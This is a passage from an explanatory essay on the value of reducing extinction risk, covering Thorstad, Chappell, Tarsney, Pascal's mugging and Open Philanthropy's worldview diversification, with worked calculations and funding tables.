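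2. Call the sum in brackets S. If humanity survives this century, it has gained one century and faces the same prospect again, so S = (1 − r)(1 + S). Solving this gives S = (1 − r)/r, and the future is worth v(1 − r)/r.
3. Now cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr.
4. Surviving is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for what follows, which adds up to v/r.
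5. The gain is fr × v/r = fv.

If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999. Yet removing a hundredth of this century's risk is worth 0.01v in both cases, where v is the value of one century. When the risk is higher, the work is more likely to prevent an extinction, but the world it saves will probably not last as long, and the two effects cancel exactly. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth 0.5v if the risk starts at 2%, and 0.05v if it starts at 20%.

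Thorstad then makes the assumptions more generous. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by a tenth.

| Assumption | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Every century is worth v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| The tenth century from now is worth 10v, the hundredth 100v | 0.5v | 50v |
| The tenth century is worth 100v, the hundredth 10,000v | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| Every century is worth v, and the cut lasts forever | 0.56v | 56v |

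Only the optimists in the right-hand column get very large numbers. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, similarly finds that a greater danger of extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing extinction.

### The time of perils

Longtermists can avoid this conclusion by denying that the risk is constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a stage in which a civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to control it. According to the time of perils hypothesis, we are living through this stage, and the risk will fall to a very low level if we survive it.

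Suppose the risk is 20% this century, and that humanity will have 10,000 safe centuries if it survives. Cutting the risk by a hundredth, to 19.8%, raises the chance of reaching those centuries by 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, so the gain is 0.002 × 10,000v = 20v. This is 2,000 times the 0.01v in the constant-risk model.

Only a demanding version of the hypothesis produces such numbers. Thorstad calculates how the gain from cutting a 20% risk by a tenth depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how low the risk falls afterwards.

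| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

He compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should try hard to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

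Thorstad then examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall, and finds each too weak.

- **Humanity will become wiser.** Ord hopes that it will become more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that uniting the world's largest countries would multiply the number of people each government cares about by 20 at most, while the risk has to fall by a much larger factor.
- **Richer societies will buy more safety.** Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which they eventually spend enough to push the risk towards zero. In that model consumption creates the danger, whereas the dangers that worry pessimists come from technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.
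- **People will settle other planets.** This protects against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks at 1 in 10,000 this century and the total risk at one in six, and most of the difference comes from engineered diseases and AI, which could probably reach Mars too.

Thorstad leaves out the argument that matters most to many longtermists, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. He says it raises too many further questions for one paper. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, takes up this argument. Some risks, such as asteroids, continue for as long as we are exposed to them. The arrival of superintelligent AI is more like a single dangerous step, because humanity either survives it or does not, and a well-behaved system might then protect against the other risks. The reply puts the chance of something of this kind securing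 our long-term survival at 5% to 10%, and acknowledges that this figure is a personal judgement.

### One credible model is enough

In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false, but thinks this hardly matters. Ord and his colleagues had used the collider to show that a tiny risk estimate can depend almost entirely on the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Chappell applies the same averaging rule to the value of the future. If a model that implies enormous stakes deserves even 1% credence, the expected stakes are enormous, unless a rival model implies equally large stakes in the opposite direction.

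With the figures above, a 1% credence in the time of perils adds 0.01 × 20v = 0.2v, while the constant-risk model adds about 0.01v. The next table shows how far the credence can fall before the time of perils no longer adds more than the constant-risk model.

| Credence in the time of perils | It contributes | The constant-risk model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2v | 0.009v |
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.01v |
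| 0.1% | 0.02v | 0.01v |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002v | 0.01v |

Thorstad calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", and Chappell replies that inconclusive arguments can still justify a credence of 1%. To show that the stakes are low, a critic has to show that the hypothesis is *vanishingly* unlikely. Chappell later called the mistake he saw in Thorstad's paper the "best model fallacy", which means calculating expected value from the most plausible model alone.

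The same fallacy can arise with a single uncertain number. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which leaves humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this rate was at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's rate, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Someone who gives the two rates equal credence should average the two survival probabilities and put the chance at about 18%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate.

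In the comments, Toby Crisford objected that a modest credence in one claim can imply an extreme credence in another. If person A gives the time of perils a probability of 10% and person B gives it 10⁻²⁰, B sounds absurdly overconfident. But if both are asked how likely extinction is in the 50th century, assuming humanity gets that far, B can give a moderate answer such as 1 in 1,000. A seems to need a far smaller number, and so sounds overconfident instead, because a long future is possible only if almost every later century is almost perfectly safe.

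Crisford withdrew the objection two days later, after noticing that the expected value can be very large without a sudden, enormous drop in risk. The risk does have to keep falling, but it can fall quite slowly. Suppose it is 1 in 10 in the first century, 1 in 20 in the second, 1 in 30 in the third, and so on. In the 50th century it is still 1 in 500, higher than B's figure. Yet humanity has nearly a one in four chance of lasting a million centuries, and cutting the first century's risk by a hundredth is worth about 290v.

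### Whether a 1% credence needs evidence

Thorstad replied in a December 2025 blog post, *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calling Chappell's move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks the time of perils is implausible to begin with and that its supporters have offered little evidence for it. He argues that saying it deserves a probability of at least 1% adds no evidence, and he objects to the conclusion depending on a number that nobody has argued for.

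One of Thorstad's arguments draws on the debate over Pascal's Wager, the claim that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Critics reply that one can just as easily imagine a god who punishes believers. Thorstad invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ without hesitation. There are countless such stories about the far future, and most are incompatible with each other, so nearly all of them must have tiny probabilities. Giving any one of them a probability of 1% therefore requires an argument.

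He also breaks the time of perils into its parts. The risk must be very high now, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a million years. Estimates of enormous value usually also assume a large and happy population. A person could give each part a fair chance and still think it very unlikely that all of them hold.

Finally, he thinks longtermists rely on small chances too often. They appeal to a small chance that the risk will fall, then to a small chance that the population will be vast, and then to a small chance that the right theory of decision-making favours gambles like these. Six independent 1% chances multiply to one in a trillion. One such appeal may leave the expected value of reducing the risk high, but several together can make it small even if the future is enormous.

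Chappell objected in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his post explained how to average over models, and that the 1% was an illustration for people who already find the hypothesis credible. He also said Thorstad was treating his own low prior as the default and asking everyone else to supply the arguments. Chappell thinks Thorstad is the one making extreme assumptions about which claims deserve only negligible credence.

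Thorstad answered that he leaves his own probabilities out of academic papers because readers dislike being told what to think. He added that most of his academic readers already find these claims less plausible than he does, and that a journal editor rejected one of his papers partly because the arguments it criticised did not seem worth discussing. David Mathers, another commenter, doubted that philosophers in general are so dismissive, since leading journals often publish work on longtermism. Mathers was not sure that Thorstad was wrong to give the time of perils a tiny probability, but would probably side with Chappell if "tiny" meant less than 1 in 10,000.

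Mathers also explained why the carols are a poor comparison. Endless carols are one very specific future, while there are many ways for the risk to be high for a time and then low. More importantly, most people do not want to die in a catastrophe, and that wish is likely to last, so people will keep trying to lower the risk, whereas hardly anyone will work towards endless carols.

Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and showing that the hypothesis is unproven does not defeat it. But Thorstad is right that the result is proportional to the credence, so a donor who would act on a credence of 1% but not on one of 1 in 100,000 needs a reason to favour one figure over the other. The human wish to survive is such a reason, because it makes a fall in risk much more likely than a random story about the future, though it does not show that the fall will be large enough or last long enough.

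### Is this century special?

William MacAskill has raised a related doubt based on base rates. If humanity lasts for a million centuries, a century picked at random has a one in a million chance of being the most important, so we should require extremely strong evidence before believing that ours is.

The time-of-perils figures show how powerful this argument would be. If there are M safe centuries ahead, cutting the risk by a hundredth is worth 0.002 × M × v. If the prior probability that ours is the decisive century is 1/M, the expected gain is 0.002v however large M is, which is less than the 0.01v of the constant-risk model. With this prior, the case for a large gain depends on specific evidence about the present. If the facts we observe, such as nuclear weapons and rapid progress in AI, are 1,000 times as likely in a decisive century as in an ordinary one, the gain rises to about 2v.

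There are two good reasons to reject the random draw. The first is that the time of perils can last for several centuries, so ours need not be the most important one. The second is that if humanity lasts for a million centuries, its most dangerous ones probably come soon after it invents the means to destroy itself, which is where we are now. A species that faced a 20% risk of extinction in every century would have about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving a hundred of them.

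One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the surprising part of the time of perils hypothesis is that the risk is high now, since humanity's long survival shows that it was low in the past. Anyone who accepts that the risk is high now must expect it either to fall later or to stay high, and neither is obviously the safer guess. Individual people rarely face a one in four chance of death repeatedly, because they usually recover from an illness or die of it.

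Another commenter replied that the danger could continue in several simple patterns: the risk might rise steadily with technology, jump once and stay high, or swing up and down over long periods. The first commenter admitted overlooking the swings, but still thought general considerations could not push the credence in a safe future much below somewhere between 10% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, the time of perils would still contribute twice as much as the constant-risk model in the example above.

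A commenter called OscarD argued that wrongly treating this century as ordinary would be a worse mistake than wrongly treating it as decisive, so even a credence below 50% that it is decisive can justify a good deal of action now. Chappell largely agreed, but noted that the decisive period may come later, which gives philanthropists a reason to invest some of their money and let it grow.

### If the future is bad, or the work does harm

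Everything so far assumes that a longer future is a better one, but averaging over models also means including those in which it is worse. A commenter called TFD objected to Chappell that one large positive term does not make a sum positive, because many moderate negative terms can outweigh it, even if none of them exactly mirrors it. Chappell agreed that his rule is about one part of the total, which other large stakes may outweigh or cancel.

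*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) defends a version of this worry. Influential estimates of the value of preventing extinction assume that people will on average have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Forecasts become unreliable over far shorter periods. The accuracy of political experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock fell towards chance within about five years, and some demographers think population forecasts should extend no further than about 30 years. The paper also uses the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that history can't be predicted, because the growth of knowledge shapes it and nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it.

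Suppose we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad. A good future of any size is then as likely as an equally large bad one, so the expected value of the far future is zero. The expected benefit of preventing extinction would come only from saving the people who would otherwise die in the catastrophe. This strong form of cluelessness makes reducing extinction risk less cost-effective than some global health charities.

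This result holds only if the good and bad possibilities balance exactly. If the future has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is 2% of what it would be if it were certainly good, so the gain of 20v becomes 0.4v. If the odds are reversed, preventing extinction has an expected loss of 0.4v. Rising life expectancy and falling child mortality are some reason to think a good future is more likely. Poor forecasts over a few decades mean that we should assume only a small difference in the odds, but they don't show that the odds are exactly even.

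Chappell thinks cluelessness drops out of the calculation. A model on which we know nothing contributes zero, so any credence in a model on which peace, education and good government tend to help the future will determine the result. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this works only if a clueless person has one exact probability. Perhaps they should instead have a range, such as a 40% to 60% chance that the future is good. The expected value in the example then ranges from a loss of 4v to a gain of 4v. Adding a certain benefit of 0.01v moves both ends slightly, but the range still includes losses and gains, so the question remains unsettled. A little credence in a more hopeful model also only shifts the range.

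Work to reduce extinction risk can also backfire. Engineers would need technology to deflect asteroids away from the Earth, and Ord warns that military or mining users of the same technology might send one towards us. If a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is only a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to lower the risk. This discount applies whichever model of the future a donor prefers, because it reduces the expected benefit to people alive today as well as to those who might live later.

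### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Even if the future is probably good, someone may refuse to base a decision on a very small chance of a very large benefit. Bostrom's story of Pascal's mugging shows why. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to give him extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in ten quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 10¹⁸ days, so the expected gain is 100 days. Pascal values his wallet at one such day, so he hands it over. The mugger can always name a number large enough to make the deal look good.

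Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny probability of a good enough outcome is better than a certain benefit of any ordinary size. Ranking options by plain expected value is fanatical in this sense. In the deworming case, Karnofsky answered the mugging by arguing that a rough estimate should count for less the larger it is. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) extends the story to examine how much this kind of correction can do.

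In Russell's example, two types of mugger are equally common. One type is honest with probability 10⁻¹⁶ and the other with probability 10⁻²⁰, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the average probability is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers a reward that looks 50% better than the wallet, which is worth one day of life, according to Pascal's guess. If Pascal guesses the higher probability, the real expected reward is about 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger must promise 10,000 times as many days, and the real expected reward is over 7,500 days. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the muggers who seem more trustworthy and accept those who seem less so.

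Correcting for error can again move an estimate in either direction. Russell adds that guesses about tiny probabilities are probably too high on average. Suppose the true value is 10⁻¹⁵, and someone is equally likely to guess ten times too high, exactly right or ten times too low. The average of those guesses is 3.7 times the true value. A donor comparing a well-tested programme with a speculative one should therefore usually reduce the estimate for the speculative one. But no finite reduction removes the problem, because a large enough promised payoff still gives the speculative programme the higher expected value.

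Another response is to ignore any probability below a threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Whether work to prevent extinction falls below such a threshold depends partly on whose action we consider. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill point out that people aren't considered fanatical for wearing seat belts on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one in a million risk of death. They think $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe from AI. Thorstad replies that this estimate covers only the ordinary uncertainty. Multiplying it by the chances of a time of perils, a vast population and the right moral theory may give a probability below even Monton's figure.

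### Tarsney's models

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney tries to measure how far the case depends on such probabilities. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life, a figure he derives from GiveWell's estimates. The alternative is to reduce extinction risk, for which he deliberately chooses unfavourable assumptions.

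1. If all of humanity spent the next thousand years doing nothing else, it could surely raise its chance of surviving them by at least one percentage point. Since $1 million buys about two trillionths of the labour available in that time, it raises the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 50 trillion.
2. After a thousand years, people begin to settle other stars at a tenth of the speed of light. The settled region is a growing sphere, so the number of people grows roughly with the cube of time. Each star supports 300 million people on average.
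3. Every year there is a fixed chance of an event that cancels the difference the money made. Humanity might die out later anyway. Or, if it has already died out, another civilisation might take its place.

The result depends almost entirely on the chance in the third step. The grant beats public health if that chance is below about 1 in 7,400 a year, or 1.3% per century. At Thorstad's 20% per century, the grant does less than a thousandth as much good as public health. In a second model, where humanity never leaves the solar system, the grant wins only if the chance is below about 1 in 80 million a year. This threshold is very sensitive to the pessimistic first step. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by 1 in 10 billion, and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as today, the grant would win at any third-step chance up to about 0.6% a year.

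Tarsney then averages over the uncertainty by giving small credences to more favourable assumptions. In the last column, 1 equals the good done by $1 million of public health spending.

| Assumptions that receive some credence | Combined credence | Good done by the grant |
|---|---|---|
| People settle the stars | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| They also become very safe (one cancelling event per million years) | 1 in a million | 47 |
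| They settle the stars, and each star powers computers running vast numbers of happy minds | 1 in a billion | 1,110 |
| All of these, at eight tenths of the speed of light | 1 in 100 trillion | 160 billion |

The grant easily wins on expected value, and by the widest margin in the least likely row. Tarsney is uneasy about this because the result may depend on a chain of assumptions whose joint probability, including the chance that the money makes any difference, is 10⁻¹⁸ or less. One reviewer told him that some of these scenarios might deserve a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With more hopeful views about the grant and about space, Tarsney thinks the relevant probability could be 10⁻⁸ or more, and most people would not call it fanatical to act on that. He concludes that the case is robust for someone who simply maximises expected value, but open to doubt for everyone else.

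Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry criticised an earlier version of Tarsney's paper in 2022. They objected that, for the first thousand years, the model leaves out doubts about whether the benefit will last, which a sceptic would have from the start. They also think that the paper's treatment of uncertainty is biased upwards, because it adds small chances of extremely valuable star systems and has to assume that the remaining possibilities, including star systems full of suffering, are not bad on average.

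Their most useful point is that the benefit to people already alive may be enough to justify reducing extinction risk. If extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of today's 8 billion people, preventing it would save 320 billion years of life, without counting future generations. The next table uses this figure and this section's earlier models to show how far $1 million must lower the chance of extinction this century to do as much good as the same money spent on public health. It values a century at 8 billion people times 100 years.

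| What the donor counts | Reduction that $1 million must achieve |
|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 1 in 32 million |
| Future generations, with a constant 20% risk per century | 1 in 400 million |
| The same, with a 1% credence in 10,000 safe centuries | 1 in 8 billion |
| 10,000 safe centuries for certain | 1 in 800 billion |

Tarsney cites several estimates of how much $1 million can reduce extinction risk. The most optimistic, from 2017, implies a reduction of 1 in 10 million, which would make the grant better than public health spending even if future generations count for nothing. A study of biosecurity spending implies between 1 in 16 trillion and about 1 in 1.3 billion. At the top of that range, the grant is worse than public health spending under constant risk, but a 1% credence in the time of perils is enough to make it better. At Tarsney's own lower bound of 1 in 50 trillion,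 the grant is worse even for a donor who is certain of 10,000 safe centuries. For the grant to be better, a donor with only 1% credence in a safe future would need that future to last more than 60 million centuries.

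## Open Philanthropy's division of money between worldviews

A donor who maximises expected value using figures like those for hens, or for 10,000 safe centuries, would give almost everything to one cause. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, chose to fund several. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes the policy as putting significant resources behind each worldview the organisation finds highly plausible. One worldview might favour malaria nets, another campaigns for hens, and a third work to prevent extinction. Supporters of different worldviews may disagree about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty, and it is often hard to tell which.

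Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy. At the time, GiveWell estimated that malaria nets saved a year of life for about $100. Open Philanthropy thought that each dollar spent on campaigns spared 200 hens from cages and gave each hen two years that were 25% better, or 100 hen-years per dollar in total. If a hen-year is worth as much as a human year, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good as nets. If it is worth a hundredth as much, they still do 100 times as much, and if hens don't matter, they do no good. The two options are about equal only for a narrow range of weights, so one is probably far better than the other. Philanthropists also lack one of investors' reasons to diversify, which is to avoid bankruptcy, so there is a case for putting all the money into the option that seems best.

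### Diminishing returns

Karnofsky's reply depends on the first grants in a field doing much more good than later ones. He guessed that a field such as farm animal welfare or AI risk could use tens of millions of dollars a year well, and that beyond this point ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 5X of good when spent on the best of ten worldviews and X when spent on any of the others. Spending the whole budget on the best one does 2 × 5X = 10X of good, while splitting it equally does 9X + 5X = 14X.

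The result changes quickly as the best worldview's lead grows. The last column applies the same rule of diminishing returns to budgets of every size.

| Advantage of the best worldview | Good done by funding it alone | Good done by an equal split | Share it should get to do the most good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10X | 14X | 53% |
| 9 times | 18X | 18X | 72% |
| 100 times | 200X | 109X | 99% |

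Karnofsky accepts that the argument works only for worldviews with fairly similar expected value. It cannot justify funding both bed nets and hen welfare to someone who believes the hundredfold figure. He doubted such figures, for reasons similar to those behind cluster thinking, and tended to think that the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable.

Errors in the estimates strengthen the case for spreading the money. Suppose one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000X at this scale, though nobody knows which one, and another is worth nothing. Funding only the worldview that looks best has a one in ten chance of picking the exceptional one, for an expected total of about 208X. An equal split always includes it and yields about 1,011X.

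### Keeping options open

Karnofsky also thought that in ten years one worldview might look much stronger than the others, and that it might not be the current favourite. If Open Philanthropy already had experienced staff and established grantees in the fields that worldview favours, it could expand its work there quickly. Working in many fields would also make it useful to donors who share its general approach but not its best guess about which worldview is strongest.

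Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding, which began in 2015, supports this argument. Alexander Berger, now the organisation's chief executive, writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that he now sees rapid AI progress as the default. When he changed his mind, the organisation already had grantees that it could help expand. One of them, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, started as a side project with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and now takes several cohorts a year.

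Karnofsky adds that a funder with ten long-shot causes can learn from its record, because if none of them succeeds, its judgement is probably poor. The failure of a single long shot shows very little. He did not recommend the policy to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, because those amounts are too small to run into diminishing returns.

### The deal behind a veil

In his other main argument, Karnofsky imagines that the worldviews belong to different people whose values would still differ however much they learned. These people negotiate before any of them knows who will end up rich, behind what he calls a "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls. They might agree that whoever gets vastly more money than the others must spend some of it on each person's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish.

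Suppose ten people are equally likely to get the money, and let X now be what a tenth of the money achieves for a person's favourite cause. Without the deal, each person has a one in ten chance of spending everything on their cause, which would achieve 2X, so their expected gain is 0.2X. If the rich person splits the money equally, each person's cause is certain to gain X. The rich person then achieves half as much by their own standard as they could have, but before the draw everyone's expected gain is five times as large.

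Each person measures only their own cause, so nobody has to compare a hen with a child, and the deal makes sense even between worldviews whose figures differ by a factor of thousands. The deal depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, each person would expect X with or without the deal, and it would only remove the risk of getting nothing. Nobody ever made this agreement, but Karnofsky thinks a funder should honour it because people would have accepted it as fair.

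### Portions with their own standards

In 2018, Open Philanthropy turned the idea into a tentative procedure. It would divide its capital into portions, which it called buckets, and each would follow a different worldview:

- a long-termist one, which judges grants by how much they improve civilisation's long-run prospects;
- a near-termist one that counts only humans;
- a near-termist one that gives most fish, birds and mammals at least 1% of a human's moral weight.

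Each portion would have its own standard for grants, so nobody would have to compare a long-termist grant with a grant for bed nets. A long-termist grant would go ahead if it did more good per dollar, by long-termist criteria, than the last dollar the long-termist portion would otherwise spend.

Karnofsky gave four reasons for not converting everything into one unit. One is that the two-envelopes problem makes the answer depend on the unit chosen. Another is that a calculation in a common unit begs the question against people who distrust such calculations. He also worried that if Open Philanthropy put all its money into one small field, such as farm animals, it would tie the reputation of careful philanthropy in general to that field's success.

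Karnofsky's remaining reason was that a funder should take an opportunity that is outstanding under one plausible worldview if doing so means forgoing only ordinary opportunities under another. He imagines a fund of $100 million. Campaigns for hens improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and nets and similar programmes improve one human year for $500. With a chicken weighted at 0.5% of a human, the campaigns do the equivalent of five human years per dollar, or 2,500 times as much as nets. A treatment for a rare disease is then found that would improve 2 million human years for $1 million. At two years per dollar, it is a thousand times better than the usual human grant but less than half as good as the campaigns. A funder who compared all grants in a single unit would refuse it. Karnofsky thinks there is a strong intuitive case for funding it, since doing so would take only 1% of the budget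 away from hens.

Open Philanthropy planned to set the size of each portion partly by its credence in the worldview. It would give more to a worldview where much more would be at stake if it were true, though less than an expected-value calculation would give. It expected long-termist work to get more than half of its capital. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for poor people based on evidence that an outsider can follow. In practice, this portion would follow GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky wanted it partly because people tend to trust a donor's values more when some of the donor's gifts are plainly charitable.

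### Trades that both sides would accept

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million a year and splits it equally between a portion for hens and a portion for people. In the first year, campaigners find willing companies and spare 10 hens per dollar, while averting a death costs $5,000. In the second year, campaigning gets harder and a cheap new vaccine arrives, so a dollar spares 5 hens and averting a death costs $2,500. The managers of the two portions could agree to give the hen portion $70 million in the first year and $30 million in the second.

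| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split: hens spared | 500 million | 250 million | 750 million |
| Equal split: deaths averted | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| With the trade: hens spared | 700 million | 150 million | 850 million |
| With the trade: deaths averted | 6,000 | 28,000 | 34,000 |

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, argues that fixed yearly budgets imply different relative values from one year to the next, so some reallocation would probably be better for everyone. For example, under an equal split, the money that averted one death could have spared 50,000 hens in the first year but only 12,500 in the second. If the managers of the two budgets shift money toward hens in the first year and toward averting deaths in the second, both can do better by their own standards, and neither has to say how many hens are worth a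 child. Sempere adds that finding a better allocation would take more work on comparing causes, and that allowing trades between worldviews would probably fix the flaw.

The managers could also share the cost of a grant. If two of them each considered a $10 million project as good as $7 million of their own best spending, neither would fund it alone, but both would gain if each paid $5 million.

Open Philanthropy described a third kind of deal, in which the split depends on how the world turns out. The long-termist portion would grow if the risk of civilisation collapsing within a century proved to be above one threshold, and the near-termist portions would grow if it proved to be below another. The organisation could even enforce a "fairness agreement", a deal that the two sides would have made before anyone had studied the risks. Karnofsky thought such agreements would favour long-termist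 work, because long-termist opportunities had turned out to be better and more neglected than one might have expected.

Trades make budgets less stable, however, and specialist staff work better with stable budgets. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to change its allocations rarely and to spread large cuts over several years. This would rule out the swap in the table unless the managers foresaw it well in advance.

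### Objections and replies

The portions rest on judgement. Karnofsky argued for 10% because less than 1% felt clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large. He proposed that staff write down their preferred splits and discuss the differences, but the funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, would decide. Outsiders can also check less than they once could. In a July 2026 discussion started by Dalva, a commenter noted that Open Philanthropy used to publish an overview of its grants, while Coefficient Giving shows only selected ones. A single formula would still require judgement, because someone would have to choose the moral weight of a hen, and that number could redirect the whole budget.

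The split can also depend on how one counts worldviews. Two questions, whether animals matter and whether the far future dominates, give four combinations. Open Philanthropy treated the two long-termist ones as nearly the same because both support similar grants. If every worldview got an equal share, long-termist work would get half the money when these two are counted separately and a third when they are counted as one. Weighting by credence mostly solves this, since dividing a worldview in two also divides the credence in it. But if every worldview gets a minimum sum to hire staff and find the best grants, each added worldview still leaves less money for the others.

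It is also unclear which worldviews to include. In a 2024 question session with Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy diversifies among views it finds plausible, and asked how seriously to take Nietzscheanism in that case.

Critics complain most about the difference between what Open Philanthropy pays to help humans and what it pays to help animals. If it pays $500 for a year of human life and a fraction of a cent for a year of a hen's, it appears either to value hens at almost nothing or to be wasting money. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that most of the money outside long-termist work should go to animals. It asked Open Philanthropy how much more it values a unit of human welfare than an equal unit of animal welfare, and what would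 change its mind. Emily Oehlsen, who then led the global health and wellbeing grants, replied that the organisation was unsure whether it should equalise marginal returns between animal and human work. She said that if it became confident that it should, and the returns differed greatly, it would probably adjust its allocation, but only after giving staff plenty of notice.

One defence is that the prices are for different goods, so there is no correct exchange rate between the worldviews for a funder to violate. Chappell offers a different defence in his 2026 post *The train to crazy town*. He suggests that maximising expected choiceworthiness, which may put everything into one option, might suit an ideal agent but is too risky for the rest of us.

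These replies work against the demand for a single exchange rate, but they don't answer Sempere, because the trade in the table leaves both sides better off without one. A funder who keeps separate portions for the reasons Karnofsky gives should still want the managers to trade.

### How Coefficient Giving decides now

Coefficient Giving now equalises returns within broad areas, but only sometimes between them. In his letter, Berger calls equalising returns a "marginalist" approach, which means moving money to the area where the next dollar does more good until the difference disappears. He says the organisation still faces some budget decisions in which more money for one worldview means less for another.

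The rule is clearest in global health, where the value of a grant per dollar must reach a set multiple of the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This bar was about 2,100 in 2023 and 2,000 in late 2025. Coefficient Giving lowered it to about 1,000 in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), so the organisation will now pay up to $100 for a year of healthy life, twice as much as before. Earlier in 2026, GiveWell lowered its own bar from 8 to 6 times the value of cash transfers.

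To compare the two, Coefficient Giving converts between the units, estimating that 1,000 in its own is about 4.5 in GiveWell's. GiveWell was therefore turning down grants that were better than some Coefficient Giving would now accept, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good at no extra cost. This is the critics' argument about prices, applied within a single worldview.

The conversion is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes a repeat of the comparison that found an 18% gap in 2022. The two organisations still nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for a sample of its own grants, which include riskier bets on policy and research, were about three times GiveWell's. It now gives both sets of researchers equal weight and uses a correction of 1.6, up from 1.18. If two evaluators with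 similar methods can differ threefold about global health and policy, a common scale for hen welfare and extinction risk would be much less reliable.

Open Philanthropy's leaders disagree about how much diversification should still count. Berger sees some extra value in GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants because they provide modest worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the global health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of funding bars already captures those benefits.

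The published figures show how much the split has changed. The AI figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| Area | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| GiveWell's recommendations | about $100 million | about $100 million | $1 billion |

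The GiveWell figures for 2024 and 2025 are yearly averages of a three-year, $300 million commitment. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10% of its 2026 giving, in line with the 2018 plan. Seven months later it raised that amount from $175 million to $1 billion, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the organisation is on track to give away $2 billion this year, so GiveWell's recommendations and AI safety account for most of its giving. Coefficient Giving says it is also significantly increasing its giving to farm animal welfare.

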